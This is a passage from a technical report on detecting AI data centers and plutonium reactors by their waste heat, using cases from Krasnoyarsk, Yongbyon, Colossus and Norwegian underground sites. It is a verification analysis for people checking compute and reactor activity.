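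The reactors left a better test than any formula. Water that passed close to a reactor core picked up radioactive atoms, which then dispersed in the river much as heat would. In 1994 the site released about 69,000 gigabecquerels of sodium-24, where a becquerel is one radioactive decay per second. Spread evenly through a year's average flow, about 87 billion cubic meters, that comes to 0.8 becquerels per liter. The measured averages were much higher:

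| Substance | If fully mixed | Measured 250 m downstream | Measured about 10 km downstream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sodium-24 | 0.8 Bq per liter | 19 Bq per liter | 2.3 Bq per liter |
| Phosphorus-32 | 0.2 Bq per liter | 1.9 Bq per liter | 0.44 Bq per liter |

The water 250 meters downstream of the outlet held 9 to 24 times as much radioactivity as full mixing would give. Ten kilometers further on, it still held two to three times the fully mixed level. These ratios are rough because the river's flow in 1994 may have differed from the long-term average, and because the result depends on how far from the bank the samples came from. Even so, the plume was far from fully mixed after 10 kilometers, though it was mixing faster than the formula for a straight channel predicts.

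If the heat of all three reactors had entered at the same outlet and dispersed in the same way, the water would have been 5 to 12 °C warmer than normal at 250 meters and 1.0 to 1.5 °C warmer at 10 kilometers. With ADE-2 alone at reduced power, the water at 10 kilometers would have been 0.3 to 0.4 °C warmer, which is above ASTER's limit. Zhang and von Hippel's condition of perfect mixing was therefore probably not met even for the one reactor.

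The next step is to allow for the size of a satellite's pixels. As long as the warm strip is narrower than one pixel, the reading depends only on the total heat and the water passing through each meter of the river's width:

ΔT = P / (ρc q W_p),

where q is the flow per meter of width, about 2.75 cubic meters per second here, and W_p is the width of the pixel. For 6 GW and Landsat 5's 120-meter pixels, the result is 4.3 °C, several times what that sensor could register. Landsat 5 was in orbit from 1984, while all three reactors were running. A clear image of the right bank from those years should show the plume.

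In the reference case, a data center discharging 100 MW into the Yenisei would raise the reading of a Landsat 8 pixel by less than 0.1 °C according to the formula, compared with a design limit of 0.4 °C. The ratios from the radioactivity imply that the water itself would be 0.1 to 0.2 °C warmer at 250 meters and about 0.02 °C warmer at 10 kilometers. A thermal satellite would almost certainly miss the discharge, and an inspector with a thermometer would have to get close to the outlet to detect it.

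### Open water in winter

A second way to look for the heat is to check the river for ice. Krasnoyarsk averages about −18 °C in January, yet Waters and colleagues report that the Yenisei doesn't freeze over there. The city is upstream of the reactors, so their heat can't be the reason.

The dam explains the open water, because water from deep in a reservoir stays above freezing all winter. At the average January flow after 1967, each degree above freezing carries almost 10 GW of heat, more than the three reactors produced together. If open water loses about 300 watts per square meter in severe cold, as estimated earlier, 6 GW would keep about 20 square kilometers free of ice, or 20 kilometers of a river one kilometer wide. The reactors would therefore have lengthened an ice-free stretch that already existed, and the end of that stretch would also have moved with the weather, so open water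 at the site after 1967 is poor evidence that any reactor was running.

From 1958 to 1967, by contrast, the river had no large dam above the site, its winter flow was about a quarter as large, and it normally froze. AD alone would have kept roughly 7 square kilometers free of ice, and all three reactors about 20. The open channel would have steamed in the cold air and looked dark against the snow in ordinary photographs. American Corona satellites photographed the Soviet Union during much of that period. The best test of whether the reactors' heat revealed them would be to compare a winter image of this stretch taken between September 1958 and 1967 with one taken before September 1958.

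### How Western intelligence found the site

Soviet planners worried from the start that heat would expose their plants. *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70* (Bukharin, 2004), published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, quotes a November 1945 letter from Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director of the Soviet atomic project, about the first plutonium plant, in the Urals. Kurchatov expected the water in the plant's cooling towers to be at about 80 °C and the steam to give the plant away, especially in winter. He urged his superiors to move it to Lake Kyzyltash, where it would need no towers. Others objected that pilots could navigate by the lake, but he replied that the area had many lakes of similar shape. The government moved the plant, and forty-two years later Landsat 5 recorded the warm plume in the lake.

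The first clues about the Krasnoyarsk site came from people and documents, according to *Mission to Birch Woods*, Lowenhaupt's account of his work as a CIA analyst. By 1948 the Soviet government had closed Krasnoyarsk to foreigners. In early 1951 a defector code-named Icarus reported that the Soviet uranium mining company in East Germany had sent many trainloads of mining equipment to a site near the city. He had the right location but wrongly concluded that the Soviets were going to mine uranium there. By 1952 every administrative center in the area had disappeared from an annual official Soviet list.

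A German prisoner of war who had worked on construction at the site for several years returned to West Germany and passed on hearsay about many kilometers of concrete-lined tunnels. Then, in early 1957, the Americans recovered a camera balloon that had drifted across the Soviet Union to the Aleutian Islands. Its photographs showed a new city and a vast mining operation.

In May 1957 an interagency committee made the site one of the region's three prime targets for U-2 spy planes. The best U-2 photographs covered a strip only five miles (8 kilometers) wide, so analysts had to decide in advance where to look, as the customers of HotSat-2 do today. The flight over the Tomsk complex that August succeeded, but cloud covered Krasnoyarsk.

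A CIA report from the same year comes from somebody who had been at the site. Burr (2018), in *CIA Debriefed Soviet H-Bomb Eye-Witness in 1957*, suggests that he may have been another returned German prisoner. He described eight watchtowers, a plant that was "entirely underground," "tremendous heat" rising from an elevator shaft all day, and workers sweating so much that they went to a free buffet for milk. Some people there were convinced that it was an atomic plant, though the guards were not allowed to speculate.

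That heat must have come from something other than a reactor, perhaps construction machinery, heating pipes or curing concrete, because the first reactor did not start until September 1958 (Waters and colleagues say 1959). The report illustrates the problem of attribution, since an inspector who took the hot air as a sign of a buried reactor would have identified the site correctly from heat that no reactor had produced.

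Warm river water did not lead the Americans to the site, because they had identified it by early 1957, more than a year before any reactor could have warmed the Yenisei. The warm water could have helped them later, when they were working out what the site did, but neither Lowenhaupt nor Bukharin mentions it.

Much of the later detail came from photographs. The CIA's *Photographic Enlargements of the Dodonovo Atomic Energy Complex, USSR* (1965) is a January memo to the head of the agency's nuclear energy division. By 1965, according to Bukharin, American intelligence had correctly identified every Soviet center for producing weapons material.

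The most detailed public account of what analysts saw is the National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Dodonovo Atomic Energy Complex* (1970), a report by the American office that studied aerial and satellite photographs. It covers only the town and its industrial area, and the government has blacked out parts of it. It lists several connections to the mountain:

| Feature | What the analysts noted |
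|---|---|
| Heating plant 1 | Possibly under construction in 1956; steam lines to the southern railroad adit, a horizontal tunnel entrance |
| Heating plant 2 | Built in 1962–63, at the same time as a steam plant in the operational area; steam lines to the utility adits |
| Main substation | Power from Krasnoyarsk, partly for the underground area |
| Second substation | Two 35-kilovolt lines to the underground area |

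A photograph of a steam line doesn't show which way the steam flows. The first line probably warmed the tunnels. The second heating plant dates from just before ADE-2 started, so its lines may have been meant to carry the reactor's heat out to the town.

The power lines would have been a poor guide to the heat released inside. A 35-kilovolt line usually carries on the order of 10 MW, so two of them would probably carry a few tens of megawatts at most. The reactors could release up to 6,000 MW because their energy came from uranium rather than the power lines, and ADE-2 generated electricity inside the mountain.

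The analysts described an above-ground industrial area of two walled sections with its own rail yard, laboratories and a cooling tower. After years of photographs, they still could not determine what it made. Railroad cars often stood there, but their shapes did not help identify the product.

A more serious failure occurred at Novouralsk, a city in the Urals where the Soviets enriched uranium. American analysts were already watching its huge gaseous diffusion plant. In a 1964 National Intelligence Estimate, the US government formally assessed that the Soviets were unlikely to be enriching much uranium with centrifuges. Bukharin reports that a full industrial centrifuge plant was operating at Novouralsk that year. Because centrifuges use much less electricity than gaseous diffusion, the new plant added little to the site's already large heat output and power demand. Similarly, analysts who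 know about an underground complex may still miss a data center inside it.

### What reactors and computers have in common

A plutonium reactor and an AI training run both have to operate for a long time. Zhang and von Hippel note that fuel needs at least several weeks in a reactor before it contains a useful amount of plutonium, so a satellite that returns every few days has many chances to detect the reactor running. In the reference case, Landsat 8 and 9 would pass about eleven times between them, though cloud would block the view on some passes.

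A 2 GW plutonium reactor that runs on natural uranium uses roughly 4 tonnes of fuel a day, because its operators remove the fuel early to get weapon-grade plutonium. That takes trains, a factory to make the fuel and a chemical plant to process it afterward. A data center needs no such traffic once its computers are installed, but it needs 100 MW of electricity. This requires either much heavier power lines than the ones at Zheleznogorsk or its own power plant, which would also need fuel deliveries.

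Reactors also run hotter than data centers. Halden's water boiled at about 240 °C, hot enough to make steam for a paper mill or to drive a turbine. Server coolant at 55 °C is too cool for either purpose, so it has to go to customers who can use warm water. It can heat buildings, as Ågesta did.

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down because its used fuel keeps decaying. One day after shutdown, a 2 GW reactor still gives off about 9 MW. A computer hall stops producing heat almost as soon as its chips stop working, though the warm water and rock around it take time to cool. An observer who arrives after a training run has ended would therefore find less heat than at a reactor that shut down on the same day.

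The largest difference is radioactivity, which makes reactors much easier to identify than data centers. Sodium-24 has a half-life of 15 hours, so finding it in a river means a reactor upstream was running within the past few days. Cesium-137 lasts for decades, and Waters and colleagues cite measurements of it in the riverbed 255 kilometers downstream of Zheleznogorsk.

Traces can also travel on clothing. In 1956 a CIA scientific officer obtained a fur hat from an ethnic German who had recently lived in Tomsk. Laboratories found 50 parts per billion of uranium on its surface, slightly enriched in the isotope used for weapons. According to Lowenhaupt, this was the first conclusive evidence of a nuclear plant there. A data center worker's hat would carry nothing comparable, because warm water from computers differs from other water only in temperature and perhaps in the chemicals the operator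 adds to keep the pipes clean.

Heat can reveal a site's power use without revealing its output. Bukharin notes that by 1965 American analysts had reasonably accurate figures for the electricity used by the Soviet gaseous diffusion plants, based on photographs and a study of the power grid. They were much less certain how much enriched uranium the plants produced, because they didn't know how efficient the plants were. An inspector who measured 100 MW of heat from a buried data center would similarly struggle to estimate how much computing it did without knowing which chips were inside.

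## Judging a site's activity from its cooling: Yongbyon and other cases

Cooling equipment has to match the heat a plant gives off, so an analyst who can identify the equipment can estimate the plant's power. CIA analysts did this in 1958 for a Soviet reactor they knew only from a film and U-2 photographs. Analysts have since tracked two North Korean reactors for years by the warm water they discharge, and researchers now use similar reasoning to estimate the size of AI data centers.

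### Four towers in a Soviet film

In September 1958, at a conference in Geneva on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, the Soviet delegation announced that the Soviet Union had just started a nuclear power station "somewhere in Siberia" and showed a film about it. The delegation said the station would have six units, each generating 100 MW of electricity at an efficiency of 22%. Such a unit would produce about 455 MW of heat and have to get rid of 355 MW of it.

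*Somewhere in Siberia* explains why Lowenhaupt doubted the efficiency figure. The station looked like the one that a U-2 had photographed near Tomsk in 1957. That station had six cooling towers under construction, presumably three for each of two reactors. The most complete tower was similar in size to those at a coal-fired power station in Tomsk, each of which shed 200 to 220 MW according to Soviet technical literature. A reactor's waste heat could therefore be estimated from the number of working towers, but the scientists who had watched the film reported between two and five. The table assumes 200 MW per tower.

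| Working towers | Waste heat | Total heat, with 100 MW of electricity | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 MW | 500 MW | 20% |
| **3** | **600 MW** | **700 MW** | **14%** |
| 4 | 800 MW | 900 MW | 11% |
| 5 | 1,000 MW | 1,100 MW | 9% |

The Soviet figure would have been nearly right if there had been two towers. Lowenhaupt went to the last showing of the film, counted four, and took one to be a spare. The film could not show which towers were working, so he inferred that three were in use from the three turbines and from the Tomsk coal station, where each turbine had its own tower.

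A colleague, Charles Reeves, then searched Soviet engineering journals and found a turbine that matched the ones in the film. It took in 298 tonnes of steam an hour, at about 108 °C, to generate 32 MW. Condensing that much steam releases about 180 MW, which is close to the capacity of one tower, so two independent lines of evidence supported the 14% figure.

The reactor's total power was still uncertain by more than a factor of two. The U-2 photographs showed a discharge pipe leading from the main pump house, so the operators could either recirculate the water that cooled the core or use it once and discard it hot. The reactor produced 700 MW in the first case and 1,700 MW in the second, with the towers shedding 600 MW in both. Lowenhaupt puts the flow through the reactor at 42,000 gallons, which makes sense as a rate per minute (2.6 cubic meters per second). Water leaving at that rate, about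 90 °C warmer than it arrived, would carry away the additional 1,000 MW.

The analysts therefore had a good estimate of the heat leaving through the towers, but only a minimum for the reactor's total heat output. Zhang and von Hippel's later figures for two reactors at the site, 1,200 and 1,900 MW, are well above that minimum.

### From a cooling tower to a river at Yongbyon

North Korea makes plutonium at Yongbyon, north of Pyongyang, in a reactor known as the 5 MWe reactor after its electrical output. The reactor produces about 25 MW of heat, so about 20 MW is waste. At first, a concrete cooling tower evaporated water to remove this heat, and outside analysts treated the white vapor above it as a sign that the reactor was running. In June 2008, North Korea blew up the tower as part of a disarmament deal. When it restarted the reactor in 2013, it used river water for cooling instead.

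The reactor could run without the tower, so demolishing the tower prevented a restart only until the operators had built another cooling system. Satellite images could also no longer show the tower's vapor, which had been easiest to see on cold, damp days. A river outlet discharges water in all weather, but an ordinary photograph does not show whether the water is warm.

*North Korea's Pursuit of an ELWR* (2024), from 38 North, a publication that specializes in North Korea, describes the present cooling system. Pumps draw water from the Kuryong River, pass it through heat exchangers and return it downstream. Analysts look for water leaving the outlet and steam leaving the turbine hall. In the autumn of 2021, thermal images also confirmed that the discharged water was warm, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Its *Thermal Imagery Analysis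 of Continued Activity at Yongbyon* reports that in January and February 2022 a half-circle of water around the outlet was free of ice in the otherwise frozen river.

A vapor plume is a useful sign of activity only at plants that evaporate water. Krawec (2025), in *A Guide to Satellite Imagery Analysis for the Nuclear Age*, gives the example of China's CFR-600, a reactor cooled by liquid sodium. The structure she identifies as its cooling tower vents heat and inert gases, which rarely form a visible cloud, so the absence of a plume does not show that the reactor is off.

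Yongbyon's second reactor is a closer match to a buried data center. It is a light-water reactor, the common type cooled by ordinary water, and was designed to produce 100 MW of heat, the same as the reference case. At full power it might turn 30 MW of that into electricity and put 70 MW into the river. If the cooling water warmed by 10 °C, the reactor would need a flow of about 1.7 cubic meters per second.

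The building appeared complete from outside by 2013, but the reactor showed no convincing sign of operation for the next ten years. 38 North notes two outlets about 35 meters apart, a small one near the pump house and a larger one to the south. Its analysts linked the larger one to the turbine hall because a satellite had photographed the open trench in March 2013, before workers covered the pipe, but they were less sure of the smaller one. No foreign inspector has checked this reactor's cooling system, whereas American delegates and international inspectors had visited the older reactor.

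### The thermal images of late 2023

In October 2023, the flow from the light-water reactor's outlets became strong and steady. In *North Korea’s Experimental Light-Water Reactor (ELWR) is Possibly Operating*, Lewis and Schmerler counted 58 consecutive satellite images from October 10 to December 21 that showed a large discharge. They concluded that the reactor had probably started in early October.

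The satellite HotSat-1, which has since stopped working, recorded how warm the water and buildings looked. The descriptions in the table come from 38 North and from *Use case* (2024) by SatVu, which sold the images.

| Date | Days since previous image | What the thermal image showed |
|---|---|---|
| October 28 | n/a | Little heat where an operating site should show it |
| November 17 | 20 | Haze that made strong sources hard to pick out |
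| November 23 | 6 | Warm discharge from the southern pumping station |
| December 6, at night | 13 | Warm water from both outflows |

The image of October 28 complicates the October start date, because SatVu found little heat even though water had been flowing out for weeks. The operators may have been testing the pumps with cold water, or the reactor may have been running at a power too low to notice. The first clear sign of heat in the series came sometime between October 28 and November 23, several weeks after the flow began. The older reactor should also have looked warm on October 28, because a shutdown that began in late September had ended in early October. It may have stopped again for a few days. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, counted eleven such brief stops in a year.

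38 North and SatVu describe the light-water reactor differently. SatVu reports thermal activity over both reactors on November 23 and December 6. 38 North found the light-water reactor's dome and turbine hall much cooler than the older reactor, with the only clear heat on land at an electrical switchyard. The light-water reactor may look cooler partly because a concrete containment about 0.9 meters thick surrounds its steel vessel, while the older reactor has no containment. 38 North doubted that the concrete could conceal most of the heat.

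Its analysts were left with two explanations. The reactor could have been running at low power, as new reactors do for six months to a year. Or the operators could have been testing the cooling system with a temporary oil heater and running the equipment on grid power, which would explain the warm switchyard.

The size of the plume makes the oil heater less likely. 38 North found that the light-water reactor's discharge was warmer and larger in volume than the 5 MWe reactor's. If the older reactor was near full power, the newer one was putting more than 20 MW of heat into the river. An oil heater would have to burn more than 40 tonnes of oil a day to supply that much. The comparison is rough, because warm water from the older reactor drifted down the bank to what may be the newer one's intake. That would make the newer reactor's discharge warmer even though the reactor produced no more heat.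 An analyst should therefore compare an outlet with its own intake, not with the river upstream of the site.

The IAEA (2023) went further than 38 North. On December 21, it announced that the discharge was warm and that this indicated the reactor had reached criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction. It added that it could not confirm the reactor's status without access to the site. The IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2024) cites as evidence that ice melted in the river and steam rose from the outflow during a cold spell in mid-December. Visible-light photographs can show both signs.

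### How the judgments changed

By August 2024, the IAEA considered the reactor to have been in commissioning since October 2023. It reported that the reactor stopped for about 30 days from mid-March 2024 and then ran intermittently. 38 North's *Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center* (2025), published in January, still called the discharge a sign of testing. It recorded no flow in April 2024 or from August until mid-November. In March 2025, 38 North reported snow-free roofs and heavy warm discharge, and wrote that these signs had appeared with few interruptions since November 2023. That is hard to reconcile with its January report, which listed the discharge as off for about four of the previous fourteen months.

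The IAEA later estimated that the reactor had run for about 70% of the time between August 2024 and August 2025, according to Burkhard and Bridges (2025), in *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea’s Yongbyon Site*. The gap 38 North saw in the autumn of 2024 accounts for most of the other 30%. The two groups, both working from images, therefore agreed fairly well on when the reactor was off, even though they had disagreed about whether to call its activity testing or operation. Neither group knew the reactor's power, but Burkhard and Bridges think it probably never reached full power in that period.

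The reactor stopped again in early August 2025. Burkhard and Bridges saw the last outflow on August 8, a brief return on November 13, and a steady flow from November 24. In an image from December 5, snow had melted around the outlet and a little on the turbine hall's roof, which they took as a sign that the reactor was producing heat. The reactor must have stopped again after that, because Birchall (2026), in *UN Nuclear Watchdog Voices “Serious Concern” As North Korea Expands Uranium Enrichment*, quotes the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, saying in November 2026 that it had been operating since the end of April after a shutdown. But Grossi had already mentioned rising activity there in mid-April, according to The Express Tribune (2026). He may have meant preparations for the restart, or later images may have led to a revised restart date.

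There has been less disagreement about the 5 MWe reactor. It stopped to refuel in August 2024, resumed in mid-October, and was probably still in the same operating cycle in November 2026. Daily NK's *Mystery at Yongbyon* reports that the reactor building has shown no outward warmth since a renovation in the summer of 2025, although the cooling water still indicates that both reactors are running.

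Analysts can miss short stops when images are infrequent. With 58 images in 73 days, they could catch a stop of two or three days. The four thermal images from HotSat-1 left gaps of up to 20 days, long enough for analysts to miss a whole shutdown. CSIS warns against judging operation from thermal images alone, because they capture only a few days in a month.

### Heat from the wrong building

Other plants on the site also give off heat. Landsat images from December 2022 and December 2023 show warm water downstream of the reactors, but CSIS notes that the pixels are too large to separate the two reactors' discharges. The 2022 warmth almost certainly came from the older reactor, since the newer one had not started, but the 2023 warmth could have come from either.

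The plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel has its own coal-fired steam supply, which it uses both for extraction and for treating waste afterward. In the spring of 2021, CSIS saw a wisp of steam or smoke from a support building and warmth over the main processing halls, and thought North Korea might be extracting plutonium or preparing to do so. The IAEA judged that steam in the summer of 2023 was consistent with waste treatment or maintenance, but linked steam in early 2025 to an extraction campaign. The vapor looks much the same in each case, so the agency also uses other evidence, such as deliveries of chemicals.

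Yongbyon's uranium enrichment plant shows the risk of relying too heavily on cooling equipment to judge a site's activity. Its centrifuges need a steady temperature. Burkhard and Bridges describe three cooling units outside the original building, then six after North Korea doubled its floor space in 2013. One unit disappeared in 2020 and the other five in 2021. According to Yoo's March 2021 newspaper report, *IAEA*, the IAEA saw no sign at the time that the plant was producing enriched uranium. A 38 North article from September 2021 suggested that the plant might not be operating.

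By August 2024, however, the IAEA reported that the plant and a new annex had continued to operate, and in late 2026 North Korea finished the exterior of another extension. Nobody has explained publicly how the plant now controls its temperature. CSIS found weak or indistinct thermal patterns at the plant in some months of 2023 when a UN panel believed it was operating.

A centrifuge plant gives off so little heat that its cooling equipment is easy to overlook. Euronews (2026) reports that CSIS saw generators, fuel tanks and cooling units at a new Yongbyon building that may also be an enrichment plant. Burkhard and Bridges describe a new building there that has six cooling units and measures 117 by 45 meters. If it used as much power per square meter as the Dutch plant at Almelo, it would give off between 0.8 and 2.4 MW. The reference case gives off at least forty times as much, so if its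 visible cooling equipment disappeared, that would be stronger evidence than at a centrifuge plant that the site had stopped operating or switched to another heat sink.

### How accurate a heat estimate can be

38 North's thermal images of Yongbyon use colors to show warmer and cooler areas, and its analysts compare one outlet with the other. The comparison ranks the heat sources but does not measure them in megawatts. An estimate in megawatts needs more information, which is usually the largest source of error.

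The river dilution formula can be rearranged to calculate the heat a pipe discharges from its flow and the temperature rise between intake and outlet. A fine-grained thermal image might give the rise to within about a degree, but it cannot measure the flow. Suppose an older photograph of the trench shows a pipe 1 meter wide. Water in such pipes usually moves at 1 to 3 meters per second, so the flow would be between 0.8 and 2.4 cubic meters per second. With a rise of 10 °C, the heat could be anywhere from 33 to 98 MW.

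A plume in a river poses a similar problem because the image doesn't show how deep the warm water goes. A warm strip 10 meters wide that is 4 °C above the rest of the river and moves at 0.5 meters per second carries about 42 MW if it is half a meter deep, 84 MW if it is 1 meter deep, and 167 MW if it is 2 meters deep.

An enclosed lake gives better estimates because nearly all the heat must leave through a surface that the satellite can see. At the heat-loss rate used earlier, 30 watts per square meter per degree, a 1-square-kilometer lake that is 3.3 °C warmer than normal is shedding 100 MW. But that rate can be a third higher or lower depending on the weather, and a 1 °C error in estimating the lake's natural temperature changes the result by 30 MW. If the two errors are independent, the estimate is 100 MW give or take 45. Weather records from the lake's shore and repeated images could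 reduce the uncertainty to perhaps 25 MW.

| What the analyst sees | Main unknown | Range for the example |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling-water outlet, pipe width known | Speed of the water in the pipe | 33–98 MW |
| Warm strip along a river bank | Depth of the warm layer | 42–167 MW |
| Enclosed lake of 1 km² | Heat loss per degree, natural temperature | 55–145 MW |
| Cooling towers, as in 1958 | Spares, and heat leaving by another route | 600 MW from towers, 700 or 1,700 MW in total |

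These ranges are illustrative, not measured error rates. Comparing two images of the same site cancels some of the errors. If the outlet, the pumps and the river level have not changed, a temperature rise half as large means roughly half the heat. An inspector with access to the outlet could measure both flow and temperature, and would probably estimate the heat to within 10%.

### Counting cooling equipment at declared data centers

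Epoch AI's method of counting cooling units, described earlier, applies the 1958 reasoning to computers. The count gives an upper limit on the facility's heat and therefore on its power. The Federation of American Scientists shows how the counting works at Colossus, xAI's data center in Memphis, Tennessee. Cooling towers appear as rectangular blocks with a row of large fans. Air-cooled chillers are smaller, with many small fans that are generally clear only in images with a resolution finer than 30 centimeters. Backup generators also stand in rows but have no fans on top.

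From this equipment, Epoch AI calculated a range of about 200 to 500 MW for Colossus, compared with a published capacity of 300 MW. A range this wide is unsurprising because fan size is only a rough guide to how much heat a unit removes, and operators also install spares, as the Soviet engineers did at Tomsk.

The electrical supply gave a tighter estimate at Colossus. The local utility had labeled one substation as 8 MW and a planned one as 150 MW in a published image. A third substation, which appeared later, was about as large as the second, so another 150 MW was a reasonable assumption. In May 2025 the utility confirmed a total of 300 MW, though the second substation was supplying 142 MW. The estimate was good because the utility had already disclosed the capacity of a similar substation.

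Estimates based on substations can still be too low if a site also generates its own power. Aerial photographs of Colossus from the spring of 2025 showed 35 gas turbines on site, when the company's permits allowed 15. By October, 12 were visible.

Analysts can also use images to check what companies announce. The developer of a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, reported in April 2025 that its steel structure was complete, but an image from that month showed that workers had not finished the foundations. The planned facility covers 100,000 square meters, a rough guide to how much space the reference case would take up on the surface.

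Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study computing and AI policy, argued in 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number or type of chips inside a building, or how much power they use. The Federation of American Scientists agrees that images cannot show the chips, but says they are good enough for a broad estimate of capacity. It also considers optical images much better for tracking construction than for tracking activity at a finished site, where little changes except the vehicles in the parking lot.

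### Why the count fails underground

If a buried data center rejects its heat through towers or chillers on the surface, an analyst can count them to estimate the heat load. Epoch AI estimates that the seven towers at Google's Omaha building handle about 30 MW each, so three or four like them would serve the reference case. A group that small could also belong to a chemical works or a cold store, so without a data hall beside it the analyst could not tell from the count what was producing the heat.

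If the heat leaves in water, there may be no outdoor cooling equipment to count. Pumps and heat exchangers can sit inside the mountain, and water-cooled chillers are usually indoors even at surface sites. The analyst would then have only an outlet and perhaps a pump house to work from, and the resulting estimate would be as loose as those in the table above. The analyst could infer nothing about the computers from the absence of cooling towers.

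Construction images would also help less at an underground site. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that the exposed foundations of a surface site can show how many rows of racks the building will hold. A tunnel entrance does not show this. Excavated rock gives a rough volume for the caverns, but the same volume could hold a few thousand chips or a hundred thousand.

Estimates for an undeclared data center also can't be checked against a public permit, because nobody files one. Epoch AI could check its Omaha estimate against a permit, and the Memphis utility published the capacity of its substations. Analysts had no permits for Yongbyon either, but they had years of photographs that showed workers laying the pipes, and reports from inspectors who had been inside the older reactor. They also knew what kind of plant they were watching.

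## How underground data centers are cooled today

The owners of commercial underground data centers, unlike the operators of Yongbyon, publish brochures and apply for permits, so outsiders can check a heat estimate against documents. But most published figures are capacities, and a site often uses much less power than its capacity.

| Site | Position | Power | Where the heat goes |
|---|---|---|---|
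| Green Mountain, Rennesøy, Norway | Six halls inside a mountain beside a fjord | 16.5 MW capacity in 2024 | Fjord |
| Lefdal Mine, Norway | 150 m into a mountainside, below sea level | Room for 200 MW, with 10 MW in operation at the last count below | Fjord |
| Iron Mountain, Boyers, Pennsylvania | 61–67 m down in a limestone mine | 15.5 MW capacity | Underground lake and a surface chiller plant |
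| Uspenski Cathedral, Helsinki | 30 m down in a bomb shelter | 2 MW, probably capacity | Sea and district heating |

### From the server to the fjord at Rennesøy

The data center on the island of Rennesøy, near Stavanger, has the fullest public record of the four. It opened in 2013 in a former NATO ammunition store at the foot of a mountain. Green Mountain's *Søknad om utslippstillatelse etter forurensningsloven* (2025), the company's application for a pollution permit, gives the total area of the six halls as 13,600 square meters.

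According to Green Mountain's web page *Cooling*, cooling units between the racks draw in the hot air behind the servers and transfer its heat to chilled fresh water, which circulates through the halls in a closed loop. At a cooling station, a titanium heat exchanger transfers the heat from the fresh water to seawater.

The seawater comes through pipes that reach 100 meters down into the fjord, which is about 150 meters deep but has a shallow sill at its mouth. Below 75 meters, the water stays at 8 °C all year. It flows by gravity into a basin below sea level at the site, so the pumps only have to push it through the heat exchanger and back out to the fjord.

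The seawater enters at about 8 °C and leaves at about 18 °C. The fresh water returning from the halls must therefore be somewhat warmer than 18 °C, which is far below the 55 °C of the coolant in the newest AI servers.

### Checking the figures with the energy balance

In October 2025 the regional environmental regulator asked Green Mountain for its cooling plant's capacity, flow and temperature rise. *Svar på forvaltningsmelding* (Follaug, 2025), the reply from the company's sustainability chief, gives the temperature rise as 10 °C, but the megawatts and the flow are blacked out in the published copy. Green Mountain tried to keep the size of its heat output private, citing commercial confidentiality and national security, since the Norwegian authorities were deciding which parts of its data centers to classify. Secrecy about cooling is therefore not by itself a sign of cheating.

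The regulator then published limits that largely fill the gap. Statsforvalteren i Rogaland's *Tillatelse til virksomhet etter forurensningsloven* (2026), the permit issued on March 31, allows the site to discharge at most 1,300 cubic meters of cooling water an hour, no more than 10 °C warmer than at the intake. With the heat capacity of seawater, that gives

0.36 m³ per second × 4.0 MJ/m³·K × 10 K ≈ 14 MW.

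This fits separate figures for the site's size. Aslesen, Gierløff and colleagues (2024) put its power capacity at 16.5 MW in *Ringvirkninger av Green Mountain sitt datasenter på Rennesøy*, an economic study that Green Mountain commissioned. At that capacity, the site could run at an average load of up to about 87% without exceeding the permit. Aslesen and colleagues expected the capacity to reach 29 MW in 2029. Cooling a 29 MW load with a 10 °C rise in water temperature would take about 2,600 cubic meters of water an hour, twice the present limit, so the company would need a new permit or a customer for the heat.

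The backup generators provide another check. Ten diesel generators, each with its own stack, stand outside the halls. The company blacked out their rating too, but Statsforvalteren i Rogaland's *Vedtak om tillatelse etter forurensningsloven* (2026), which gives the reasons for the permit, states that their combined fuel input is more than 50 MW and each one's is less than 15 MW. At a typical efficiency of 40%, they could supply at least 20 MW of electricity, more than the whole site needs.

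The trade publication Computer Weekly reported that the water returns to the fjord at 20 °C, a rise of 12 °C, which is inconsistent with the other published figures. At the permitted flow, that rise would amount to 17 MW of heat. The figure appeared in an article about a planned lobster farm, for which 20 °C is the ideal temperature, so the company may have rounded it up. The permit now rules out such a rise.

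Some of the company's marketing claims also need qualification:

- Green Mountain claims that 3 kilowatts of power provide 1,000 kilowatts of cooling. At a 10 °C rise, that takes 25 liters of seawater a second, and 3 kilowatts could lift this flow about 8 meters. The claim is plausible for the seawater pumps, but probably leaves out the freshwater pumps and the fans in the halls. Green Mountain's *Sustainability Report 2021* (2022) gives an average PUE of 1.2 for all the company's sites.
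- The company claims that the warm discharge has no negative effect on the fjord. The regulator agreed that the discharge had not degraded the water so far, but found too little knowledge of its long-term effects and ordered a study.

### Lefdal and the arrival of AI

The Lefdal Mine data center, farther north on the Norwegian coast, has much more room to grow. It occupies a former olivine mine beside a 565-meter-deep fjord. CleanTechnica's *Norwegian Data Center Finds The Ideal Home In A Retired Mine* (2018) reports that the data center extends 150 meters into the mountainside. As at Rennesøy, seawater at 8 °C cools a closed freshwater loop through heat exchangers. According to the electrical supplier ABB, the halls are below sea level, so the operator does not need powerful pumps to lift the seawater.

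Computer Weekly's *Sustainability credentials of underground datacentre in Norway lure green investment fund* reported 10 MW in operation, in a mine with 75 halls and room for 200 MW. The mine has more cooling equipment now. According to the business news site BeBeez, one level has twelve heat exchangers of 7.5 MW each, which together are rated to remove 90 MW of heat, nearly the reference case. Removing that much with a 10 °C rise in seawater temperature would take 2.3 cubic meters of water a second, about six times the permitted flow at Rennesøy. The rating doesn't show that the mine has ever released 90 MW.

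Suppliers quote a PUE of about 1.1 for Lefdal, and Rittal's *Lefdal Mine* compares this with a German average of 1.7. Rittal also reports that Mercedes-Benz moved part of its high-performance computing there in early 2022. Taiga Cloud, which rents out AI chips, later put its Norwegian servers in the mine. Sigma2, the state company that provides Norway's scientific computing, chose Lefdal for its supercomputer Olivia, which entered service in 2025. Olivia has 304 NVIDIA superchips and probably draws less than 1 MW, so hosting a national supercomputer does not necessarily mean that a site releases much heat.

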